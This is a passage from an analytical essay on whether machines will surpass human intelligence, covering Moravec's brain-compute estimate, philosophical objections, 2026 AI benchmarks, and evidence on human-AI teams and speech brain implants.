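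Needing more examples is not much of a handicap when examples are plentiful or a machine can make its own, as chess programs do by playing themselves. It is a bigger handicap in a war, a new epidemic or a negotiation with a stranger, where there may be only one chance to learn. Some of the decisions that most affect who controls the Earth are made in situations like these.

Moravec observed in 1978 that computers were worst at what people find most natural, such as seeing, hearing and common sense. His explanation was that people devote a large share of their nervous system to these abilities. Computers have since learned to see and hear well, but they still have much more trouble controlling robotic hands.

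### Moravec's estimate of the brain

Moravec spent about 25 years trying to work out how much computing a brain does. He started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because neuroscientists understood it fairly well and because robot vision programs did a similar job. In the version that Moravec published in 1998, the calculation goes like this:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibers, and each reports on an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image.
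2. The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
3. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for one detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second.
4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimeters, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina.
5. If the rest of the brain computes as much for its size as the retina does, matching it takes 100,000 times as much.

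10⁶ detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second

10⁹ × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴ instructions per second

This is only 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron. Moravec admitted that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. He was estimating the computing power needed for a program to do the same job as a group of about a thousand neurons without copying each one. That is a sensible goal for someone who wants a clever robot, but it assumes that such shortcuts exist throughout the brain, and he had examples from only a small part of it.

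The fourth step understates the size of the retina. Moravec described it as less than a centimeter square and half a millimeter thick, but anatomists put its area at about 11 square centimeters. With that area and Moravec's thickness, the brain is only about 2,700 times as large as the retina, and the estimate drops from 100 trillion instructions a second to about 3 trillion. Correcting other errors would raise the estimate. For example, the retina does more than detect edges and movement, so a program that did all of its work would need more than 100 instructions per detection.

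Moravec's answer also depended on his method. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that he first compared switching in brains with switching in circuits, and got a trillion operations a second. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons and got 10 trillion. In the 1990s he scaled up by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and got 100 trillion (10¹⁴). Joseph Carlsmith reviewed several methods in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He thought 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough, but took figures from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ seriously. Moravec's number is best read as a guess that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction.

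Even so, a single chip is now in the same range. Nvidia rates its Rubin chip, which went on sale in 2026, at 50 petaflops (5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second), 500 times Moravec's figure for the brain.

| | Human brain | One Rubin chip |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 10¹⁴ (Moravec); 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ (Carlsmith) | 5 × 10¹⁶ at peak |
| Memory | 10¹⁴ bytes (Moravec) | 2.9 × 10¹¹ bytes |
| Power | About 20 watts | Well over 1,000 watts |

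Nvidia's and Moravec's figures count different operations, so they don't show that one of these chips is equivalent to 500 people. Nvidia's figure is a peak rate for multiplying four-bit numbers, while Moravec's instructions could do more than multiply such small numbers. The chip also reaches its peak rate only on work that it can split into many parallel streams. Brain-like computation probably suits it because, as Bostrom noted in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, such computation is highly parallel.

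Memory is a bigger difference. Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion connections, which is about 350 times what the Rubin chip holds. He also noticed that useful computers have tended to have about a megabyte of memory for every million instructions per second, and that machines with much less seem fast but can run only small programs. The Rubin chip is far below that ratio. Engineers have to link many chips together to hold a large model, and the chips then spend part of their time waiting for data.

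The comparison also leaves out the program, which McCarthy had thought was all that AI lacked. He joked that AI needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". He and Moravec were each partly right, because machines learned to see and use language only after computers became thousands of times more powerful and researchers found training methods that used that power. If Moravec's figure is even roughly correct, a lack of raw speed no longer holds machines back.

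Some comparisons of this kind are worthless. NASA's *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* gave the brain's processing rate as about 10¹⁰ bits per second per kilogram and a silicon microprocessor's as 10¹⁶ to 10²². It described this as an "enormous disparity in potential intelligence" that had alarmed some people. At the lower microprocessor rate, a milligram and a half of chip would match a whole brain, yet no chip in 1980 could hold a conversation. Moravec's 1978 calculation, in the same units, gives the brain a rate about 3,000 times higher than NASA's.

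The trouble is partly that the ratio measures how quickly small parts change state, whether or not those changes accomplish anything. Dividing by weight makes it worse. Chips weigh almost nothing, and their weight has never been what stopped anyone from building an intelligent machine. (It would matter more for a spacecraft, which may be why engineers at NASA thought of it.)

### Objections in principle

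Some philosophers and scientists have argued that no amount of hardware would be enough. Their objections matter to the argument about dominance only if they imply that machines will perform worse than people.

John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that running a program is never enough for understanding. He imagined himself in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding a word. A computer, he argued, does nothing but follow such rules. Many philosophers reply that the whole system of man, rulebook and notes might understand Chinese even if the man does not. Searle answered that he could memorize the rulebook and still not understand Chinese.

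Searle's argument doesn't show that machines can't supersede people, because his story grants that the answers are as good as a native speaker's. If he is right, a machine might run the world without understanding it. That lack of understanding would greatly affect whether such a future was worth having, but it wouldn't prevent it. Gary Chapman was therefore wrong to call the argument "devastating" to Moravec and others who expected machines to supersede people, as he did in the 1999 Los Angeles Times article *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?*

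Chapman also reported a more practical objection from Rob Kling, who organized a symposium on intelligent machines. Kling pointed out that companies build machines, and they wanted robot arms and expert systems for narrow jobs, not general intelligence. This was a fair description of 1999, but by 2026 some of the world's largest companies were competing to sell general-purpose AI.

Hubert Dreyfus's objection, unlike Searle's, implies a limit on what machines can do. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that human skill depends on know-how that people acquire by having bodies and living among other people, and that nobody can write down as rules. An expert driver, for example, sees when to brake without calculating it. If intelligence requires such skill and machines can only follow explicit rules, machines will fail at everyday tasks however fast they run.

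Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of his time, which depended on rules written by their programmers. But modern AI systems learn from examples, and much of what they learn is also know-how that nobody has written down. They now handle ordinary language and common sense far better than he thought a computer could. Only his argument that intelligence needs a body remains, and robots can test it.

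Roger Penrose's objection rests on a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable, and Gödel showed how to construct one. Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that human mathematicians can see that such a statement is true, so they must be doing something that no set of rules, and so no computer program, can do. If his argument were sound, people could do some mathematics that no digital computer could.

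Penrose's argument is weakest where it claims that mathematicians can "see" that Gödel's statement is true. To know this, they have to know that the rules are consistent. A program can also prove that if its rules are consistent, the statement is true. The argument requires people to know that their own reasoning is consistent, but people make mistakes, so it is hard to see how they could know this. Even if the argument were sound, machines might still become dominant, because controlling the Earth does not depend on proving Gödel statements. Penrose also attributed the ability he thought machines lack to undiscovered physics in the brain, and engineers might one day build machines that use the same physics.

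### Machines and people in late 2026

Penrose's own subject is now among the machines' strongest. FrontierMath is a collection of difficult problems that mathematicians wrote for the research institute Epoch AI, with answers that a computer can check. Tier 4, the hardest level, consists of research-level problems. When Epoch launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best AI system solved about 5 percent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI (September 2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

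The two scores come from different versions of the test. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, June 2026) uses a corrected set of 43 problems, published after an update that addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. Some of the early failures may therefore have been due to errors in the problems. Those errors can't account for most of the improvement, though, and very few people could solve even a handful of the problems in the corrected set. The result doesn't refute Penrose, since none of the problems requires the kind of insight he has in mind, but it weakens his objection as a reason to expect machines to fall behind.

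ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to learning from few examples. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) presents a set of small interactive games without instructions. Players have to work out by experiment what the controls do and how to win, and the score takes account of how many moves they need. People can solve all the games. The best AI score at launch was about 0.5 percent. By late July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16 percent, according to *Claude Opus 5* (ARC Prize Foundation, July 2026).

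GPT-6 Astra then got two very different scores on the same day, which the foundation published in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). Each score came from a different harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its choices. Astra scored 62.7 percent on the Standard harness, which treats every company's model alike, and 99.9 percent on the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view.

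The lower score is fairer for comparing models, but the higher score is more relevant to what machines can do, because a harness is part of the machine, just as a notebook is part of a person's equipment. The higher score does not show how well the system would do on problems that its harness did not suit. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra has artificial general intelligence, the ability to do the full range of mental work that people can.

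People still do better at open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but in both cases the researchers who wrote the papers rejected the results. Another run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly. Two cases are very few, and companies had released stronger models by October. Even so, the contrast with FrontierMath is suggestive. Developers can train a model by trial and error on mathematics problems with definite answers, because a computer can mark every attempt. Nobody has a list of correct answers about which research is worth doing, and a machine that ran a society would face many such questions.

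People also lead at physical work. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, robots in a simulated house had to do 50 household tasks, many involving several rooms and many steps. Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak (2025) reported in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* that their winning entry scored 26 percent, including credit for partly finished tasks. Most adults would find such chores tedious but not difficult. The result is about a year old, which is a long time in this field, and simulated hands may be clumsier than real ones. But robots cannot learn housework from the internet the way language models learned to write, because there is no comparable record of what hands feel and do.

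LeCun thinks this weakness is fundamental. *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (Alliancy, September 2026) reported his view that large language models, the systems behind most current AI, are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that predicting text teaches a machine too little about how the physical world behaves. In his view, an intelligent machine needs an internal model of the world to predict the effects of its actions and plan accordingly, and it should learn that model largely from video and other sensory data.

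The best reply is that models first trained on text now do things that seem to require such planning. A player of ARC-AGI-3 has to discover how an unfamiliar world works and act on what it learns, and scores rose from almost zero to 62.7 percent in about six months with systems that still use language models. LeCun can answer that a small game is far simpler than a kitchen because it has no friction, no soft objects and no penalty for breaking a plate, and the evidence from robotics supports him on that point.

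LeCun disputes only the method, however. He has said many times that machines will eventually surpass people at everything people can do. If he is right about language models, machines can still pass the limits of the brain, but their builders will first have to make a different design work.

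## Whether people working with machines can keep up with machines alone

If machines pass the limits of the brain, people can still use machines to compete with them. Stonier expected people with computers to outdo people without them (premise 2), but the machine may still come to do the decisive work in such a partnership (premise 3). Jastrow thought the partnership would be short, while Kemeny thought it could last. There is now a good deal of evidence on both premises from people who use ordinary computers, with no implants.

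### Licklider's partnership

In the spring and summer of 1957, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider kept a record of his working hours. He spent about 85 percent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, he reported in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, by looking things up, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements to a common scale. Once he spent several hours making the results of six speech experiments comparable, then needed only a few seconds to compare them. He had studied only himself and hoped he was not typical.

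Licklider wanted computers to take over this clerical work. People would set the goals, form hypotheses, judge the results and handle rare situations that the program did not cover. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data and answer questions, quickly enough for person and computer to work together as colleagues do.

He distinguished this partnership from two other arrangements. In one, which he called "mechanically extended man", a person supplies all the direction and the machine extends an arm or an eye. In the other, which he suggested calling "humanly extended machines", engineers try to automate a job completely, fail, and keep people on to do the rest. He thought some systems of this second kind already existed in 1960.

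Licklider did not expect the partnership between people and computers to last forever. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much military thinking by themselves before 1980. That left about 15 years to use the partnership, though he added that the number "may be 10 or 500".

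His figure of 85 percent also implies a limit that he did not mention. If a computer did all the clerical work instantly, the other 15 percent would still take him as long as before, so he would finish less than seven times as fast. That would be an enormous advantage over a colleague with no computer. But a machine that could also do the remaining 15 percent would not be limited by his speed.

### Whether a tool can be part of a mind

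Perhaps the person and the machine should not be treated as separate competitors. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argued that thinking often takes place partly outside the head. Their principle is that a process we would call thinking if it happened in the head should also count as thinking when it happens elsewhere. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while imagining the turn takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, so by this principle pressing it is part of their thinking.

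Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is about two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it, because his notebook serves the same function as her memory.

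This does not make every book in a library part of its readers' minds. Otto's notebook qualifies because he rarely acts without consulting it, can get at it easily, and automatically trusts what he finds there. He also consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it, although Clark and Chalmers were less sure that this was necessary. They thought the internet would probably fail several of these tests, except for someone who relied on computers unusually heavily, used them skillfully and trusted them. That description now fits many people. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark wrote that it is people's "basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems".

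Adams and Aizawa made the main objection in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*. They argued that Clark was wrong to conclude that an object is part of a person's mind just because the person relies on it. They illustrated this with a joke that a pencil thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Nerves act on muscles, they pointed out, but are not parts of muscles.

The joke is a little unfair to Otto's notebook, because Clark and Chalmers did not rely on connection alone. They argued that the notebook does the same job as memory, which a pencil does not. Adams and Aizawa therefore need their further claim that thoughts differ in kind from notes. They argued that thoughts have meaning without anyone agreeing on it, whereas the marks in a notebook depend on such agreement. They also argued that brains process information differently from electronic devices, citing as evidence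 that only brains could handle language and recognize faces in varied conditions. A cheap phone can now do both, so this evidence no longer holds, though the two kinds of processing may still differ.

If Clark and Chalmers are right, a person who relies on an AI system may form one larger thinker with it, and it would be odd to say that the machine had surpassed her. But the larger thinker could still lose to a machine working alone. For Otto's notebook to count as part of his mind, Clark and Chalmers require that he trust it automatically. Someone who trusts an AI system's answers this way will be right exactly as often as the system is. The more fully the system meets this requirement, the less her own judgment adds to its answers, though she may still have chosen the questions.

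### When the person helps

The claim that humans and AI work best together may mean that a person does better with AI than without it, or that a person with AI does better than AI alone. Evidence for one is often not evidence for the other. A shopkeeper adds up bills better with a calculator than without one, but correcting the calculator's sums by hand would not improve them. Stonier's argument requires only the first claim, but for a partnership to last on merit, people with machines must do better than machines alone.

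Suppose a machine is right 95 percent of the time. Its user checks every answer, overturns 10 percent of the right ones by mistake and corrects half of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 85.5 stay right and 2.5 are corrected, so the pair is right 88 percent of the time, 7 points worse than the machine alone. If the same user works with a machine that is right 70 percent of the time, 63 answers stay right and 15 are corrected, so the pair is right 78 percent of the time, 8 points better than the machine alone.

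To find where the user stops helping, let p be the machine's accuracy, a the share of its right answers that the user overturns, and c the share of its wrong answers that the user corrects:

accuracy of the pair = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)c

Subtracting p gives the difference that the user makes:

gain = (1 − p)c − pa

The user helps if the gain is above zero, which means:

p < c / (a + c)

With a at 10 percent and c at 50 percent, the limit is 0.5 / 0.6, or about 83 percent.

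| Machine alone | Right answers the user leaves alone | Wrong answers the user corrects | Pair | Difference the user makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 25% | 70% | +20 points |
| 70% | 63% | 15% | 78% | +8 points |
| 83.3% | 75% | 8.3% | 83.3% | None |
| 95% | 85.5% | 2.5% | 88% | −7 points |
| 99% | 89.1% | 0.5% | 89.6% | −9.4 points |

The user in the table never gets worse at the job, but as the machine improves, it makes fewer mistakes for her to catch and gives more right answers for her to overturn. At 95 percent accuracy, right answers outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so even someone who caught every mistake would make the results worse overall if she overturned more than one right answer in 19.

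Real users would probably change their habits. They might learn to trust a better machine and overrule it less, but its remaining mistakes might also be harder to spot. If both a and c fall to zero, the user does no harm and no good. Users could also become better judges. Brodey and Lindgren, in *Human Enhancement Through Evolutionary Technology*, urged engineers in the 1960s to build machines that develop their users' skills, so that "men evolve intelligent machines and intelligent machines evolve men". (Reliance on AI may instead erode those skills.)

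The formula also weights all mistakes equally. With the 95 percent machine, the user corrects 2.5 answers in every 100 and spoils 9.5, so she is still worth having if correcting an answer does more than 3.8 times as much good as spoiling one does harm. At an airport, missing a bomb does far more harm than searching a harmless bag, so it makes sense to keep a guard alongside the scanner even if he lowers the share of bags that the airport classifies correctly.

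### Chess

Chess players began experimenting with computers as partners soon after a machine first beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. The following year Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with a computer at each player's side. Kasparov recalled in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but that this match ended 3–3 because the machines cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

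In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. According to Kasparov, a strong player with an ordinary laptop was too good for Hydra, a machine built specially for chess. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who ran three computers at once. They were weaker players than the grandmasters they beat, but very good at getting their computers to examine the right positions. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with the machine mattered more than the strength of the player.

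The override condition helps explain their success. Chess programs of that time were known to play poorly in certain positions, such as blocked ones where a plan takes many moves to succeed. An experienced user could overrule the program in those positions and accept its moves elsewhere, which kept c high and a low.

The economist Tyler Cowen made freestyle chess a model for the future of work in *Average Is Over* (2013), but it has become a weaker model since. Programs became faster and then began to judge positions with neural networks, which removed many of their blind spots. The best are now rated around 3,600 on lists that rank computers, while the highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. The two scales are not strictly comparable, because top programs seldom play rated games against people. On a single scale, a player rated 700 points below an opponent would be expected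 to score less than 2 percent of the available points.

The closest thing to freestyle chess today is correspondence chess, in which players have days to choose a move and may use any program. Nearly all games in recent world championship finals have been draws, which suggests that even the best players now add very little that an opponent with a good program can't counter. The draws don't prove that players add nothing, because perfect play in chess may well lead to a draw, and direct matches between these players and the best programs working alone are rare.

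In chess, the period when a person could improve on the best machine seems to have lasted about fifteen or twenty years, near the short end of Licklider's range. Most work is less favorable to machines than chess, which has fixed rules, no hidden information and a clear result.

### Experiments on human-AI teams

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Because the tasks differed, the paper gives differences in performance in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual results vary. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, usually considered a medium to large effect. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

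That average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In more than 95 percent of the setups, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice.

One team of researchers found both patterns with the same experimental design. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and people with the AI 69 percent. When identifying birds in photographs, the AI alone was again right 73 percent of the time, but people alone were right 81 percent of the time and people with the AI 90 percent. By the formula above, people must have corrected at least 63 percent of the AI's mistakes about birds and overturned at least 5 percent of its right answers about reviews. These results fit Vaccaro and colleagues'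 suggestion that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own opinion, though neither task tested it directly.

Most of the AI in those experiments was built for one narrow purpose. A newer review in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, and draws on 420 papers that hardly overlap with the older set. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.35. The tasks were different and the margins of error overlap, so this does not show that the shortfall has grown. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight unusual experiments, the shortfall was 0.20.

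Only 171 of the review's 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. Researchers have studied whether AI helps people far more often than whether people help AI. The review also included only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so many of the experiments must have used AI systems much weaker than those of late 2026. If stronger systems outperform people at more tasks, the pattern in the older experiments suggests that more teams of people and AI will do worse than the AI alone.

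AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers for this review. The three researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and a model from a second company checked another 30. The review was therefore also produced by people working with machines, and the machines did most of the reading. The researchers warn that their checks were small and that different models may make the same errors.

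Partnership looks most promising when the person and the AI divide the work. In most experiments, though, both did the whole task, and the person then chose between the two answers. Licklider had proposed that each do the parts it did better. A team that knows in advance which parts those are can beat either member alone, since neither has to correct the other. Only three experiments in the 2024 review tried this, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily have been chance. In the 2026 review, teams that divided the work did significantly better than teams that did not, although Vaccaro and colleagues caution that these teams may have differed in other ways too.

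### Medicine, forecasting and software

Diagnosis is a good test because doctors are highly trained and the right answer is often known. In a 2024 trial, Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases and let half of them use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 percent and the others 74, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, though the researchers had written its instructions carefully. Many of the doctors with GPT-4 apparently couldn't make full use of its advice.

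McDuff and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in 2025 with a Google model designed for diagnosis. Twenty clinicians worked on 302 hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and listed up to ten possible diagnoses for each. Their lists included the right one in 36.1 percent of cases without the model and 51.7 percent with it. The model's own lists included it in 59.1 percent, so clinicians improved greatly with the model's help but still did worse than the model alone. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* also cites work by Brodeur and colleagues, who found that a newer model beat doctors on several tests of diagnosis and treatment decisions, including some that used real emergency cases.

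In all these trials, the machine worked from a case that somebody had already examined and written up. A doctor on a ward has to notice that the patient is limping, or that her husband answers every question for her, before anyone can write it down. The trials are therefore evidence that the machine reasons better from a case file, which is only part of a doctor's work.

Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) asked 991 people to forecast the answers to six questions. Some could consult a language model instructed to forecast well, some a model instructed to be overconfident and ignore how often such events usually happen, and the rest a weaker model that would not make predictions. Forecasts in the first two groups were 24 to 28 percent more accurate than in the third. Surprisingly, the overconfident model helped about as much as the good one, perhaps because people filtered out its bad advice,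 or because discussing a question with almost any capable model makes people think harder about it. The trial mainly compared groups of people, so it is evidence that models help forecasters, but not that people improve on what models can do alone.

The best evidence from real workplaces comes from software development. Early trials found that AI made programmers 21 to 56 percent faster at isolated tasks. In 2025, METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, found that 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks on projects they knew well when they could use AI, although they believed it had sped them up. When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, many programmers withheld tasks that they did not want to do without AI, which made the speedup harder to measure.

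*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 programmers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it is added. The researchers compared each programmer's output before and after they started using AI, and accounted for other trends by using colleagues whose AI use had not changed as a comparison group.

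Programmers' output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI and kept rising with practice. The company came close to its target in the tenth month. The extra changes were no smaller or more trivial than earlier ones, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The programmers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The company also paid for unlimited use, and He and colleagues consider its results an upper bound for the industry. The results still strongly support the premise that people with machines outcompete people without them.

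By the end of the study, about 90 percent of the pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written code. Each human reviewer had twice as many pull requests to review as before, and automated reviewers soon covered more of them than people did. When people did review a change, they increasingly approved it without comment. A separate analysis of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found that people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code. Careful review therefore takes longer while reviewers also have more code to check.

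The company did not have to reverse or repair changes more often than before. Human review may have been catching little that mattered, so the company lost nothing by doing less of it. Or the damage may take longer to appear, for example when nobody remaining understands how the program works. Either way, people at this company gave up much of their checking although nobody had shown that the machines didn't need it. Smith had predicted that people would stop checking once it was no longer worthwhile, but here they began to stop when they ran out of time.

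### What people still contribute

A defender of partnership can say that these tests leave out what people are there to do. People decide what the work is meant to achieve, know things about the situation that the machine doesn't, and are responsible for the result.

A competent person can sometimes rightly overrule a machine that reasons better, because the person knows more about the situation. A manager who had lunch with a customer's brother may know that the customer is about to go bankrupt. But once an AI system can read the company's messages and listen to its meetings, the manager's advantage shrinks to what people tell her in private. Such private information may matter much more in politics or diplomacy than in bookkeeping.

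Making people responsible for a team's decisions gives them a place in it but doesn't necessarily improve it. The law may require a doctor to sign a diagnosis, but if she can't tell a good diagnosis from a bad one, her signature only provides someone to blame. That is still useful, because a doctor who could lose her license has a reason to insist on safe equipment. But she can be held responsible without making each decision. Elevators once had operators, and building owners are still liable for accidents now that passengers press the buttons.

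Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, connect responsibility to the extended mind differently. They reject the charge that Clark and Chalmers commit a fallacy, but argue that a mind extends into a tool only if the whole system takes responsibility for what it means by its words and symbols. A doctor and her AI system may together meet this standard if she stands behind the diagnosis and would withdraw it on finding that it contradicted the evidence, but not if she signs it without reading. On this view, the people at the software company who approved changes without comment were moving away from a shared mind, however much they relied on their tools.

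Setting goals is the most important human contribution for the question of dominance. People who set the goals and can change them keep the final say, however little of the work they do, just as a general can command soldiers who shoot better than he does. The experiments don't show machines taking over this role, because the researchers chose the tasks. Machines could therefore, in principle, do all the decisive work in the sense of premise 3 while people stayed in charge.

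But people rarely know exactly what they want until they see the options. City officials who ask for less traffic may discover, when they read the plan, that they also want to keep the old market. To set goals well, someone has to understand what the machines propose and what they have done so far. People read a few hundred words a minute, and the reviewers at the software company were already falling behind. People will probably have to ask a machine to summarize the work and point out the choices that matter, but then they will see only the choices that the machine selected.

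## Connecting brains directly to machines

The reviewers at the software company fell behind partly because people can read only a few hundred words a minute. A brain-computer interface, which links a brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or writing signals to it, might seem to solve this problem. Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink, sees this as its long-term purpose. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) quotes him as saying, "We have a bandwidth problem." He thinks that fingers are too slow and that a connection carrying more information per second would let people "be symbiotic with AI".

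If Musk is right, people could keep up with machines by connecting their brains to them, and the best thinkers on Earth would be partly human. That would work only if the connection between person and computer is what holds the person back. An implant would also have to beat speech and typing, and none has yet clearly done so for anyone who can speak and type normally.

### How an implant reads speech

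The best-documented implant belongs to a man whom researchers call T15. He has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, and it has paralyzed him and made his speech very hard to understand. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe how he used the system at home for nearly two years. It works in five steps:

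1. Surgeons placed four small arrays of 64 electrodes each in the part of his brain that controls the muscles of speech.
2. When T15 tries to speak, neurons there fire, and the electrodes pick up small changes in voltage. Wires through his skull carry the signals to computers on a cart.
3. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates which sound of English he is trying to make.
4. A language model turns the likely sounds into the likeliest words, from a vocabulary of 125,000.
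5. The words appear on a screen. T15 can correct them with his eyes or a cursor, and a synthetic version of his old voice can read them aloud.

The network that does the third step is called a decoder, and it has to learn what one person's signals mean. Researchers show the user sentences, he tries to say them, and the decoder adjusts until its output matches the text. The signals drift over time, so T15's software keeps adjusting the decoder in the background. Some of this learning may carry over between people. According to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*, Neuralink says that in a single experiment it moved a cursor decoder from one participant to another, changed only 1 percent of it, and got better results than with the second person's own decoder.

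T15's implant decodes the lip, tongue and jaw movements he is attempting, not his thoughts in general, and takes over from nerves and muscles that no longer work. Those movements evolved to produce speech at normal speaking speed, so a device that reads them will probably approach that speed but not go far beyond it.

Researchers have also decoded some imagined speech, which might avoid the physical limits of speaking aloud. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that such a decoder has to distinguish words the user wants to say from words they are silently reading, considering or holding back. The user therefore has to choose and confirm their words, and extra electrodes do not help them choose faster.

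### Speed and accuracy since 1988

In 1988 Lawrence Farwell and Emanuel Donchin let healthy volunteers spell words without moving. The volunteers wore electrodes on their scalps and looked at a grid of 36 letters and commands whose rows and columns flashed in turn. When the row or column containing the wanted letter flashed, their brains produced a distinctive response about a third of a second later. The response was faint, so each choice took many flashes, and the volunteers spelled about 2.3 characters a minute.

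Engineers usually convert such results into bits with a formula from Jonathan Wolpaw and colleagues:

bits per choice = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂ [(1 − P) / (N − 1)]

Here N is the number of options and P is the chance that the system picks the right one. With 36 options, each choice carries 5.2 bits if the system makes no mistakes and 4.6 bits if it is 95 percent accurate. Either way, the 1988 speller delivered just under 0.2 bits per second.

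The formula assumes that the user wants every option equally often and that the system offers everything he might want. *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Jayalath, Ballyk and Parker Jones, 2026) shows how misleading accuracy can be when these assumptions don't hold. If a user may want any of 1,000 equally likely words, a system that can decode only 50 of them, but decodes those without error, conveys 0.28 bits per intended word. A system that can decode all 1,000 and is right half the time conveys 3.98 bits. The first system conveys less because it can't express 95 percent of what the user wants to say.

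This matters for the speech implants of the 2020s because the earliest had tiny vocabularies. Most of the figures below come from *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) and from Card and colleagues. The figures for Metzger and colleagues, except vocabulary size, come from *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*. Each row describes one participant.

| Study | Words per minute | Wrong words | Vocabulary |
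|---|---|---|---|
| Moses and colleagues, 2021 | 15 | 26% | 50 |
| Willett and colleagues, 2023 | 62 | 24% | 125,000 |
| Metzger and colleagues, 2023 | 78 | 25% | 1,024 |
| Card and colleagues, 2024 (T15) | 32 | 2.5% | 125,000 |
| Card and colleagues, 2026 (T15, using his voice) | 31 | Under 1% | 125,000 |
| Card and colleagues, 2026 (T15, mouthing silently) | 50 | 3.5% | 125,000 |

Accuracy has improved remarkably, but no system in the table is both the fastest and the most accurate. T15 also has to choose between speed and accuracy. He prefers to mouth words silently because it is faster and less tiring, though the decoder then makes several times as many mistakes.

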